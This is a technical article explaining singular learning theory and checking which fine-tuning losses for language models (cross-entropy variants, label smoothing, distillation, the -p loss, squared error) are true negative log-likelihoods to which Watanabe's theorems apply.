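# Which fine-tuning objectives are conditional log-likelihoods, and so covered by singular learning theory

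## What singular learning theory asks of a loss

Singular learning theory describes how Bayesian learning proceeds, as data accumulate, in models whose best-fitting parameters are not isolated points. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s onward, using tools from algebraic geometry. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by half the number of its parameters. Watanabe's central result instead uses the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum and can be far smaller than this.

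Watanabe's theorems apply when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a statistical model. Fine-tuning trains a language model on demonstrations of good answers, on people's choices between two answers, or on numerical rewards, and each method minimises a different loss. Some of these losses are negative log-likelihoods and others only resemble them. The usual sampling routine returns an estimate of the learning coefficient λ for any loss that has a gradient, so getting an estimate doesn't show that the theorems apply.

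### Likelihoods and posteriors

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting w of its d parameters. A language model fits the description: for a prompt x and weights w it gives a probability p(y|x,w) to every response y. Hold the observed y fixed and let w vary, and the same number becomes the likelihood of w. Its logarithm is the conditional log-likelihood, "conditional" because the model predicts y from x and does not try to predict x. For n observed pairs, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

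L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

and ordinary training looks for a w that makes it small. Averaging over the source of the data, instead of over a sample from it, gives the population loss L(w). Nobody can compute L(w) exactly, but the geometry in the theory is the geometry of L(w).

Singular learning theory does not require a model of how prompts are distributed. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write the full model as p(y|x,w)q(x), where q(x) is the true distribution of inputs. Because q(x) does not depend on w, it cancels in any comparison between two parameter settings, so the theory applies to a conditional likelihood as well as to a full one.

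A Bayesian learner begins with a prior density φ(w) over parameters and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. After rescaling, so that it integrates to one, the product is the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)).

The exponential here is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the n observed outcomes. With any other loss in the exponent, the exponential is no longer the probability of anything, though it still gives a distribution over parameters, called a Gibbs posterior, which has theorems of its own.

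### Regular and singular models

Much of classical statistics assumes that the model is regular, meaning that different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. A model that fails either requirement is singular. Entry (i, j) of the matrix is the average, over outcomes drawn from the model, of the product of the derivatives of log p with respect to w_i and w_j. The matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move. If it is not invertible, a small step in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

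The smallest useful example has one yes/no outcome and two parameters, a and b. Let the log-odds of "yes" be ab, so that the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). The settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) make identical predictions because ab = 6 for both. The Fisher information matrix is p(1−p) times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its determinant is zero for every a and b. If the true probability is 1/2, the best parameters are those with ab = 0. They form the two axes, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there. Neural networks contain many such products, since each layer's weights multiply the output of the layer before.

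Some of this redundancy is uninteresting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who has brought the theory to deep learning, points out that one can scale up the weights into a unit and scale down the weights out of it almost anywhere in a network, and that the theory would be a technicality if this were the only redundancy. The theory has content because the redundancy differs from point to point. On the cross, a point such as (1, 0) has one free direction, along its own arm. From the origin, one can move along either arm without changing the predictions, but not along both at once.

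As the amount of data grows, the posterior of a regular model approaches a normal distribution around the single best parameter. In a singular model, the best parameters can form a shape such as a cross, which no normal distribution matches, so the posterior needs a different description.

### The free energy formula

That description runs through the free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw,

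which is minus the log of the probability that the model and prior together give to the whole data set. One can restrict the integral to a region of parameter space. The log of the posterior odds of region A against region B is then F_n(B) − F_n(A), so the posterior prefers regions of low free energy. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the formula on which the rest of the theory hangs:

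F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n.

Here w₀ is a parameter that minimises the population loss. The term n L_n(w₀) penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, at a rate set by λ. The multiplicity m is the number of directions that tie in setting λ, and when it is above one it slightly reduces the total. The remainder R_n is random, but its distribution approaches a fixed one as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models.

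How the first two terms trade off depends on n. Suppose region A has a λ lower by 10 and region B has a loss lower by 0.01 per example. Region B then has an advantage of 0.01n from its lower loss and a penalty of 10 log n from its higher λ, and the two are equal at about n = 9,100. Below that n, the posterior concentrates in region A, which is simpler, and above it in region B, which is more accurate. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) points out that if the losses are exactly equal, λ alone determines which region the posterior favors.

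Here, n is the number of data points, not the number of training steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the two separate. The formula ranks regions by posterior preference, while the time at which training moves from one region to another depends on optimisation. Wang and Murfet call the link between gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis with some evidence, not a theorem. Any use of λ to explain the effects of fine-tuning also relies on that hypothesis, whichever loss is used.

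### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

The definition of λ needs no probability model at all. Let K(w) be any non-negative analytic function (one that equals its own power series near each point) with minimum value zero. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, and this fixes both λ and m. For a loss, K is the excess loss L(w) − L(w₀). If K is a non-degenerate quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the set K < ε is an ellipsoid of width proportional to √ε, its volume goes as ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Flatter and more tangled minima leave more volume at each ε, and their λ is smaller. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, set two functions of two parameters side by side: w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, while w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. They also give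 the coefficient a reading in bits. Once the permitted error is small, halving it again costs λ further bits of precision in specifying the parameters.

The free energy is minus the log of the integral of φ exp(−nK). Parameters with K well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, so it is roughly the volume V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The free energy is therefore roughly λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. This sketch ignores sampling noise. The posterior contains the empirical loss L_n, not the population loss L, and the theorem's technical conditions serve largely to control the difference between them.

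To compute λ exactly, one looks for coordinates in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and the volume element is a similar product with powers h₁, h₂ and so on. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of ratios equal to it. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists shortcuts. If K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, λ is the sum of their coefficients, and if K is a product of such functions, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. λ is strictly less than d/2 if the matrix of second derivatives is degenerate at some best parameter where the prior density is positive.

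In the example, the log-odds are a×b and the true probability is 1/2, so the excess loss is log cosh(ab/2), which is close to (ab)²/8 when ab is small. This is a product of a² and b², each with coefficient 1/2, so λ is 1/2, whereas half the parameter count is 1. The tie makes m = 2. With a flat prior on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the volume is V(ε) = √(8ε) × (1 + ½ log(1/(8ε))). The factor of ε^(1/2) matches λ = 1/2, and the logarithm matches m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, about 13 per cent of the prior lies within the tolerance, compared with 0.06 per cent for a regular bowl, (a² + b²)/8.

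At n = 1000, the complexity terms of the formula come to ½ × 6.91 − log 6.91, or about 1.5, while parameter counting gives 6.9. Both figures leave out the bounded remainder, which is of order one and so could matter when the total is only 1.5. We can check its effect here by replacing the sample loss with the population loss, which makes the integral easy to evaluate. Minus the log of the integral is 1.3 for the a×b model and 5.1 for the regular bowl, so most of the gap remains when the constants are included.

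### The local coefficient and how to estimate it

A neural network's loss has many minima, and we usually care about the one that training reached. Lau and colleagues therefore define the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a minimum w* by the same volume law, but measure volume only within a small ball around w* that contains no parameter with lower loss. In the example, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the cross, but the multiplicity is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere.

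For large models nobody knows how to find Hironaka's coordinates, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The idea is to let the parameters wander at random near w* and to record how much the loss rises. Suppose the volume law is V(ε) = cε^λ, and draw parameters with density proportional to exp(−nβK), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The value of K along the way then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiply the average rise in loss by nβ and λ comes out. This is the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

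λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The choice of β comes from Watanabe's 2012 paper, which proves that at this temperature the posterior average of nL_n has the same leading terms as the free energy. Lau and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on the distance from w* to keep the sampler near it. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at each step.

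The estimator is unbiased only in the limit, and convergence can be slow. In the a×b model, with the population loss in place of the sample loss, its expected value at the origin is about 0.29 at n = 1000 and 0.41 at n = 1,000,000. Both are below the true value of 0.5 because of the logarithm that comes with m = 2. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the same function, u²v², as one of its two test cases for estimators.

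Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) found in *From Global to Local* that existing convergence proofs for Langevin-type samplers restrict how fast the gradient may grow, typically to linear growth. A deep linear network, which multiplies N matrices together, breaks that restriction when N is above one, because its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. The support for the method is therefore empirical. Furman and Lau tested it on deep linear networks, whose coefficients are known exactly, and recovered them closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on the same kind of network and found that a version with adaptive step sizes did best. Practitioners still tune the settings partly by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) looks for a loss that climbs above its value at w* and then levels off,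 and leaves the best way of tuning as an open question.

All of these checks used likelihoods as losses. For another loss, a stable and repeatable λ̂ may well measure volume correctly, but it does not necessarily govern a free energy.

### Four questions for an objective

Whether Watanabe's theorem covers a given fine-tuning objective comes down to four questions.

1. Does the loss pass the normalisation test, if necessary after multiplication by a positive constant?
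2. Are the data independent draws from a source that the trained parameters do not affect?
3. Is the loss a sum over those draws?
4. Do the technical conditions hold, namely an analytic loss, a compact parameter space and relatively finite variance?

A loss passes the normalisation test if exp(−loss), times some weight that does not depend on w, sums to one over all outcomes for every value of w. That product is then a model, and the loss is its NLL up to a term that does not depend on w, which cancels from the posterior. Multiplying the loss by a positive number s does not move its minima or change λ, since the set where sK < ε is the set where K < ε/s. It does change how quickly the posterior sharpens, as if there were s times as much data.

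The a×b model passes because 1/(1 + e^(−ab)) and 1/(1 + e^(ab)) add up to one for any a and b. A loss equal to one minus the probability that the model gives to the actual outcome fails, even though it is smallest when the model is certain and right. If p is the probability of "yes", the sum of exp(−loss) over the two outcomes is e^(p−1) + e^(−p), which is 1.21 at p = 1/2 and 1.37 at p = 1. Weighting the outcomes or rescaling the loss by a factor s cannot fix this, because no weighted sum of e^(sp) and e^(−sp) is constant over a range of p.

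Passing the test shows that a likelihood exists, but the theorem also requires X₁, …, X_n to be independent draws from one fixed distribution q. Demonstrations collected before training can meet this requirement, whereas responses the model generates during training cannot, because their distribution changes with the weights. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) face this problem when they extend the theory to reinforcement learning. Data from the policy at w₀ give a likelihood only for w₀, so Bayes' rule cannot compare w₀ with other parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* therefore uses a generalised posterior instead of the ordinary one.

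The third question matters because the proof treats n L_n(w) as a sum of n independent random terms and applies a central limit theorem to it. A loss that compares each example with the average of its batch makes the terms dependent, even if the examples are independent. The answer to the question also determines what n counts. n may count responses or comparisons between responses, but it must count the unit that the source supplies independently.

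Some of the technical conditions are easy to meet, but relatively finite variance is hard. Compactness requires a closed, bounded parameter region with a well-behaved boundary, and one can simply choose such a region. Practical work doesn't always do so, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the quadratic penalty, which extends to infinity, departs from the theory. Analyticity excludes losses with corners. There is also an integrability condition. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) gives a recent statement of the hypotheses for finite sets of outcomes, where part of this condition holds automatically. This case covers language models with a maximum response length, because they have only finitely many possible responses.

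### When the model does not contain the truth

Write f(y, w) for the excess loss of w on a single outcome, log p(y|w₀) − log p(y|w). Its mean over the true source is K(w). Relatively finite variance says that for some constant c₀,

mean of f² ≤ c₀ × mean of f

for all w. (Watanabe's 2012 paper asks for this only near the minimum.) The condition says that the noise in the loss has to die away along with the loss itself. If a parameter is almost as good as the best one on average, then it has to be almost as good on nearly every outcome too. In the a×b example both sides shrink as (ab)², and their ratio tends to 2.

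The example meets the condition because its true source is realisable, meaning that the model contains it, so q = p(·|w₀) for some w₀. Any setting with ab = 0 gives the fair coin. Every realisable source meets the condition because the model is normalised. Since p(·|w) and p(·|w₀) both sum to one, K(w), the mean of f, equals the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1. For small f that expression is about f²/2, so the mean of f is at least a fixed multiple of the mean of f². The first step of this argument doesn't work for a loss that fails the normalisation test. The test therefore provides the control over noise that the free energy formula depends on, as well as deciding whether to call a loss a likelihood.

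Without realisability, the averages are over q, but the argument requires averages over the model's best distribution, p(·|w₀). The formula still makes sense, with w₀ the closest approximation to the truth and λ the coefficient of L(w) − L(w₀). Watanabe requires relatively finite variance as a separate assumption. The 2012 paper notes that this condition holds if the source is realisable or the model is regular for it. It also notes that the condition does not hold in general when the source is unrealisable and the model is singular, though some such pairs of source and model do satisfy it.

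Troiani and Murfet remark that the condition forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution, so it fails when two optimal parameters give different ones. For example, a model of a fair coin might allow only heads probabilities of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good on average, but each toss moves the log-likelihood ratio between them by 0.41 in one direction or the other, and after 1000 tosses the typical gap is about 13. That gap is larger than any complexity term here, and it grows as √n, whereas the formula's complexity term grows as log n.

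The other way leaves a single best distribution and is harder to spot. *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example. The true distribution is a standard normal in the plane, centred on the origin. The model is a normal distribution of the same shape, centred on the point (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), where a is its only parameter. The squared distance of that point from the origin is 1 + a⁴. Near a = 0, the model's centre therefore moves almost exactly along the unit circle around the origin, and the model is almost equally wrong at every point on the way. The mean excess loss is a⁴/2. But the predictions change at first order in a, and the mean square of f is about a². The ratio of the mean square to the mean excess loss is about 2/a², which grows without bound as a approaches 0.

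Each member of this model is a normal density, so the model passes the normalisation test. Its data are independent, its loss is analytic and is a sum over the data, and restricting a to a closed interval makes the parameter space compact. The only condition it fails is relatively finite variance, and the formula fails as a result. Volume scaling gives λ = 1/4, which makes the complexity term 1.7 at n = 1000. But random variation in the data moves the best-fitting a away from zero by an amount of order n^(−1/6). The resulting change in nL_n is of order n^(1/3), and is about 6 for a typical sample of 1000. Watanabe finds that the expected loss approaches its limit at the rate n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n.

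A fine-tuned language model is singular and is unlikely to contain the exact distribution of human demonstrations or preferences. It therefore falls into the one case where relatively finite variance needs a separate argument, even when the objective is clearly a likelihood.

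## Cross-entropy in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on prompts paired with answers written by people or other models. Its standard loss, cross-entropy, is exactly the negative conditional log-likelihood. Practitioners often modify this loss by averaging it over tokens, weighting some examples more than others, softening the targets or replacing the logarithm with another function. Most of these modifications fail the normalisation test.

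### From token losses to the probability of a response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

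−log p(y|x,w) = Σ_t −log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1), w).

Each term on the right is the cross-entropy loss on one token, so the total is the NLL of the whole response given the prompt. The product of the token probabilities passes the normalisation test with no extra weight, because summing over the last token turns its factor into one, and the same step can be repeated for each earlier token back to the first.

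The loss must include the token that ends a response. Without it, the product of token probabilities is only the probability that a response begins with those T tokens. Summing this over all openings of T tokens gives the probability that the model writes at least T tokens, which depends on w. A response cut off by a length limit needs no end token, because only its opening was observed.

*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) derives the population version from Gibbs' inequality: the expected NLL is the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the model contains the source, the source is therefore its best fit. Several of the modifications below change this.

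### Masking the prompt

The probability of prompt and response together is p(x|w) p(y|x,w). SFT code usually sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, which drops the first factor and leaves the conditional likelihood. For conversations with several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The user's second message may depend on the assistant's first answer, but its probability given the conversation so far does not depend on w. Multiplying exp(−loss) by the user's probabilities, a weight the test allows, gives a distribution over whole conversations.

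*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang et al., 2024) keeps the prompt in the loss and finds that this helps most when instructions are long and outputs short, or when there are few training examples. This loss is also an exact negative log-likelihood, but of prompts and responses jointly. Its best parameters and its λ can differ from those of the masked loss because the weights must also fit the prompts.

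Other work gives the prompt a fractional weight c. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that for training data with short answers, weights from 0.01 to 0.5 did best on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while weights near 1 did best on long-answer benchmarks. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports on 525 models trained with separate loss weights for prompt and response tokens. With weight c on the prompt and 1 on the response, exp(−loss) is p(x|w)^c p(y|x,w). Summing over responses leaves p(x|w)^c, whose sum over prompts depends on w unless c is 0 or 1.

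A closely related loss is an exact NLL. Suppose we unmask each example's prompt independently with probability c. The resulting data set has an exact likelihood, and the fractional loss is its NLL averaged over the random choices of which prompts to unmask. The two losses have the same population loss, and hence the same λ. Relatively finite variance also carries over to the fractional loss, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. But exp(−n × fractional loss) is still not the probability of any data set, so the posterior is a Gibbs posterior. Several of the losses below are also averaged NLLs for altered data.

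### What counts as one observation

The source supplies whole conversations, so n is the number of conversations. Tokens within a response are not independent, since each depends on the ones before it. If someone collects five answers to every prompt, the independent unit is the prompt with its five answers. Making three passes over the same data does not change n.

The free energy integral is the same whether we count conversations or tokens, because n times the loss per conversation equals the number of tokens times the loss per token. The choice does affect λ log n and the sampler's inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, where the count appears without the loss. For 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, log n is 9.2, while the logarithm of the token count is 15.4. The resulting difference in the complexity term, λ log 500, does not grow with the data, so it falls within the theorem's remainder.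 A comparison between two regions that ignores the remainder can still give different results under the two counts.

### Averages and weights

Training code rarely minimises the plain sum. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with two different averages in turn (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). It first divided the total loss of a batch by the number of output tokens in the batch. Later it divided each conversation's loss by the conversation's length and then averaged over conversations, so that long outputs counted for less.

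If the batch is the whole data set, the first average divides every term by the same constant and remains an exact likelihood. The second does not, because dividing by the length T raises the response's probability to the power 1/T. If a prompt has two possible responses, one with a single token and probability p and the other with two tokens and probability 1 − p, the sum of exp(−loss) over them is p + √(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 1 and 1.25 at p = 3/4. No weights or rescaling make this sum constant, as a likelihood requires.

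Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Model Can Help Itself* which distribution such a loss fits on average. With one response per batch, this tilted distribution is the source distribution with each response's probability divided by its length and the total rescaled to one. If the two responses above are equally common, the length-averaged loss is lowest at p = 2/3. Keeping each response with probability 1/T, where T is its length, and summing its token losses would give an exact likelihood with the same best fit. Length averaging is therefore again a likelihood for altered data in the averaged sense. For realisability to imply relatively finite variance, the model must contain the tilted distribution, not the true one.

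Their lemma also covers token averages over small batches, where the divisor varies from batch to batch but the tilt is slight. In a batch of 64 responses averaging 500 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens gets about 3 per cent less weight than one of 100 tokens. Averaging within each response instead gives the longer response 90 per cent less weight than the shorter one.

Training code can switch between these losses by accident. To save memory, it often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that averaging the loss over each piece separately weighted examples equally, when the intent was to weight tokens equally. Switching to a summed loss, the plain NLL, generally produced better models. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a custom loss is averaged over the tokens in all the pieces if its function accepts a count of prediction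 targets, and is divided by the number of pieces if it does not. One function argument can therefore determine whether the objective is a likelihood of the recorded data.

Fixed weights on examples work in the same way. A single weight for all examples only rescales the loss. If the weight s varies, exp(−loss) is p(y|x,w)^s, and its sum over responses depends on w whenever s differs from 1. Giving an example a weight of 2 is the same as recording it twice, which gives the likelihood of a data set whose entries are not independent. If the weights are rescaled so that none exceeds 1, the weighted loss is the average NLL when each example is kept with probability s. If s depends only on the prompt, the weighting changes the mix of prompts but not the distribution of responses to each prompt, so the source remains the best fit. Weights that depend on the response, such as those taken from rewards,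 change the distribution of responses that the model fits.

### Smoothed labels and a teacher's probabilities

Label smoothing moves a fraction β of the target away from the recorded token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary of V tokens. The token loss becomes

−(1 − β) log p(y_t) − (β/V) Σ_v log p(v).

Label smoothing fails the test for the recorded tokens. With two possible tokens and β = 0.1, the sum of exp(−loss) is 1 when both have probability 1/2, but 0.92 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose instead that each target token is replaced, with probability β, by a token drawn at random, while the original text stays in place as context for later predictions. The ordinary NLL of this noisy copy, given the prompt and the clean response, is an exact conditional negative log-likelihood, so it passes the test. Its average over the noise is the smoothed loss.

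In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) give another interpretation of smoothing, as Bayesian estimation with a prior on the predicted probabilities. That prior contributes a factor for every token, whereas the prior φ(w) in Watanabe's theorem stays fixed as n grows. Huang, Lu and Zeng use smoothing because instruction tuning made the models they tested overconfident. Smoothing reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark with almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped less in smaller models of the Llama 3 family.

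Distillation replaces the recorded token with the probabilities t_v that another model, the teacher, assigns to each token v at that position. The loss, −Σ_v t_v log p(v), is the average NLL of a token drawn from the teacher, so it is also a likelihood for altered data in the averaged sense. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the excess loss f at every position is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. For bounded losses, this implies relatively finite variance, since f² is at most f times the largest value of f.

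The contexts must still come from a fixed source. Li and colleagues study a model that does not meet this condition, because it trains on its own sampled answers and then generates the next batch with its updated weights. Each batch comes from a frozen snapshot, but earlier training produced that snapshot, so the whole run has no fixed source. With the other settings matched, refreshing the generator gave 65.0 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 40.7 per cent for a generator frozen at the start.

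*Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues, 2020) treats the vector of soft targets as the observation itself. Cross-entropy is then not a likelihood, because its exponential does not integrate to a constant over all possible vectors. The paper adds the missing normalising constant, using a distribution from *The continuous categorical* (Gordon-Rodriguez and Loaiza-Ganem, 2020). The result is an exact likelihood, but its minimum differs from that of plain cross-entropy. With two tokens and a teacher that always gives the first a probability of 0.9, the normalised loss is lowest when the student gives it about 0.99995, whereas plain cross-entropy is lowest at 0.9. Normalising did not reliably improve results in the paper's experiments. On CIFAR-10 image classification, it scored 87.6 per cent against 87.0 for ordinary label smoothing in an unregularised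 network, but had no advantage once the network used batch normalisation. On the video game Pong, it lowered the score from 20.9 to 8.8.

### Replacing the logarithm

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) keep the recorded tokens but change the loss applied to each token's probability p. Their main family of token losses is (1 − p^α)/α. As α goes to zero this becomes −log p, and at α = 1 it is 1 − p, which they write as −p because the constant has no effect on training. The gradient with respect to the recorded token's logit has size p^α(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.01, that is 0.99 under −log p and 0.0099 under −p, so tokens with low probability have almost no effect on training under −p.

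The models were fine-tuned on 67,000 worked maths solutions, 23,000 medical reasoning examples and 40,000 synthetic puzzles, in which the model reads words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent, except for the puzzles, where they are exact matches. The second column gives the average probability that the models assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

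| Task and model | Probability before | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Training with −log p gives better results than training with −p when the model starts with little knowledge of the task, but worse results when it already predicts the demonstrations well. Other tests fit this pattern. In seven low-resource languages, −log p scored 16.1 and −p scored 11.5 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, while in coding −p scored 77.8 and −log p scored 74.7. On general instructions, judges preferred the −p model in 41 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters and in 57.5 per cent at 14 billion.

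Part of the large maths gap may come from how the answers were sampled. Li, Qiu and colleagues sampled them at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The −p loss sharpens those probabilities. If 70 per cent of demonstrations continue with one token and 30 per cent with another, the expected −p loss is lowest when the first token has probability 1, while the expected NLL is lowest when it has probability 0.7. Sharpening helps when only one answer is right, and lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without fine-tuning, from 38.2 to 43.7 on their own average of maths scores by changing only the temperature.

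The other explanation is noise in the demonstrations. On the OpenBookQA science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 95.0 per cent with the NLL and 93.4 with −p. After Li, Qiu and colleagues corrupted a small share of the labels, it reached 27.0 with the NLL and 91.6 with −p. The collapse is hard to attribute to the NLL's minimum. If the right label remains the most common one, the best fit still gives it the highest probability, so either the optimisation went wrong or the corruption was systematic. Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove that each loss improves faster at its own end of the range, but only for the first instant of training and under strong simplifications. They measure improvement by the expected value of −p, which is the population version of one of the two losses they compare.

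With −p as the loss, exp(−loss) sums to e^p + e^(1−p) over a vocabulary of two tokens. This is e times the sum for the loss 1 − p, which failed the test in the previous section, so −p fails too. Dividing by the sum would give a genuine model, but it could not assign any token a probability above e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent.

With three or more tokens, we can find every loss of this kind that passes. Let g(p) be exp(−loss). Moving a little probability from one token to another leaves the sum of g over the tokens unchanged only if g has the same slope at both probabilities. Those two probabilities can vary freely because a third token can absorb the difference, so g must be a straight line and, up to a constant factor, the loss is −log(ap + b). If b = 0, this is the NLL. If b is above zero, the loss can be written −log((1 − ε)p + ε/V), which is the exact NLL for data in which each recorded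 token has been replaced by a random one with probability ε. This loss also discounts unlikely tokens, but with ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 it does so only below a probability of about one in a million, whereas the −p loss already discounts a token at 0.01 a hundredfold.

Dynamic fine-tuning, the method of *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies each token's NLL by its probability p and holds the multiplier constant when differentiating. The printed loss is −p log p, but the gradient is that of −p, so anyone estimating an LLC must record −p as the loss. Besides −p, Li, Qiu and colleagues tried dropping tokens with p below 0.2 from the NLL, which did about as well in maths. If the current model sets the cut-off, the loss is discontinuous in w and therefore not analytic. It is also zero both for a perfect model and for one that gives every recorded token a probability below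 0.2. If the base model sets the cut-off once, before training, as in one of their ablations, the mask is fixed and the loss is a likelihood for altered data.

### When each prompt has one recorded answer

An SFT data set often records a single answer per prompt. A few tokens into the answer, the context is usually unique in the data, so it has only one recorded next token. The training loss is lowest when that token has probability one, which softmax approaches only as the gap between the token's logit and all the others goes to infinity. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses a model that trains only its last layer. In that model, no finite weights attain the lower bound on the loss, and when the data allow the model to approach the bound, gradient descent sends the norm of the weights to infinity. Recording several answers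 per prompt does not fully prevent this, because the loss is still lowest when every token that never follows a given context has probability zero, which also requires an infinite gap.

Singular learning theory concerns the population loss, which can have a minimum at finite parameters even when the training loss does not. If 70 per cent of annotators would answer "yes" to a question and 30 per cent "no", the best log-odds are log(7/3), or about 0.85, whichever answer the data set records. If everyone would answer "yes", as they might to an arithmetic question, the population loss at log-odds u is log(1 + e^(−u)), which keeps falling as u grows. No w₀ minimises this loss, and the volume law depends on the prior. The loss is below ε when u exceeds roughly log(1/ε). Under a standard normal prior, the volume of that region shrinks faster than any power of ε, and the free energy grows like (log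 n)²/2 instead of λ log n. Under a prior that falls off as e^(−au), the volume law gives λ = a, regardless of the network.

A compact parameter space rules out such cases by bounding the parameters. If u is restricted to the interval from −10 to 10, the minimum lies on the boundary at u = 10. The loss rises linearly from there, so λ is 1, twice the regular value for one parameter. But the slope at the boundary is only about 0.00005, so the posterior does not concentrate there until n is well above 20,000.

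After one or two passes over its data, a model is usually far from any boundary. It is also not at a local minimum, which the definition of the LLC requires, and a sampler that finds lower loss further out can return a negative estimate. Label smoothing gives the loss a finite optimum. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the best logit gap is about 14. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, can also give a finite optimum. But if its coefficient in the average loss stays fixed as n grows, the penalty in the exponent grows in proportion to n, so it acts as part of the loss and moves the minimum that λ describes.

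## Squared error

Squared error is the usual loss when a model has to predict a number. Fine-tuning uses it to train reward models on numerical ratings and value heads in reinforcement learning, and one method applies it to people's choices between two responses. It is an exact negative log-likelihood when the outcome is a real number, but not when the outcome is one of a few labels, even if the labels are written as numbers.

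### The Gaussian reading

Let r(x,w) be the network's output for an input x, and suppose that the outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean r(x,w) and a fixed variance σ². Minus the log of its density is

−log p(y|x,w) = (y − r(x,w))²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

The last term does not depend on w, so plain squared error, (y − r)², is the NLL for σ² = 1/2, up to a constant. For a continuous outcome, the normalisation test uses an integral instead of a sum. The integral of exp(−(y − r)²) over y is √π for every r, because changing r only shifts the curve.

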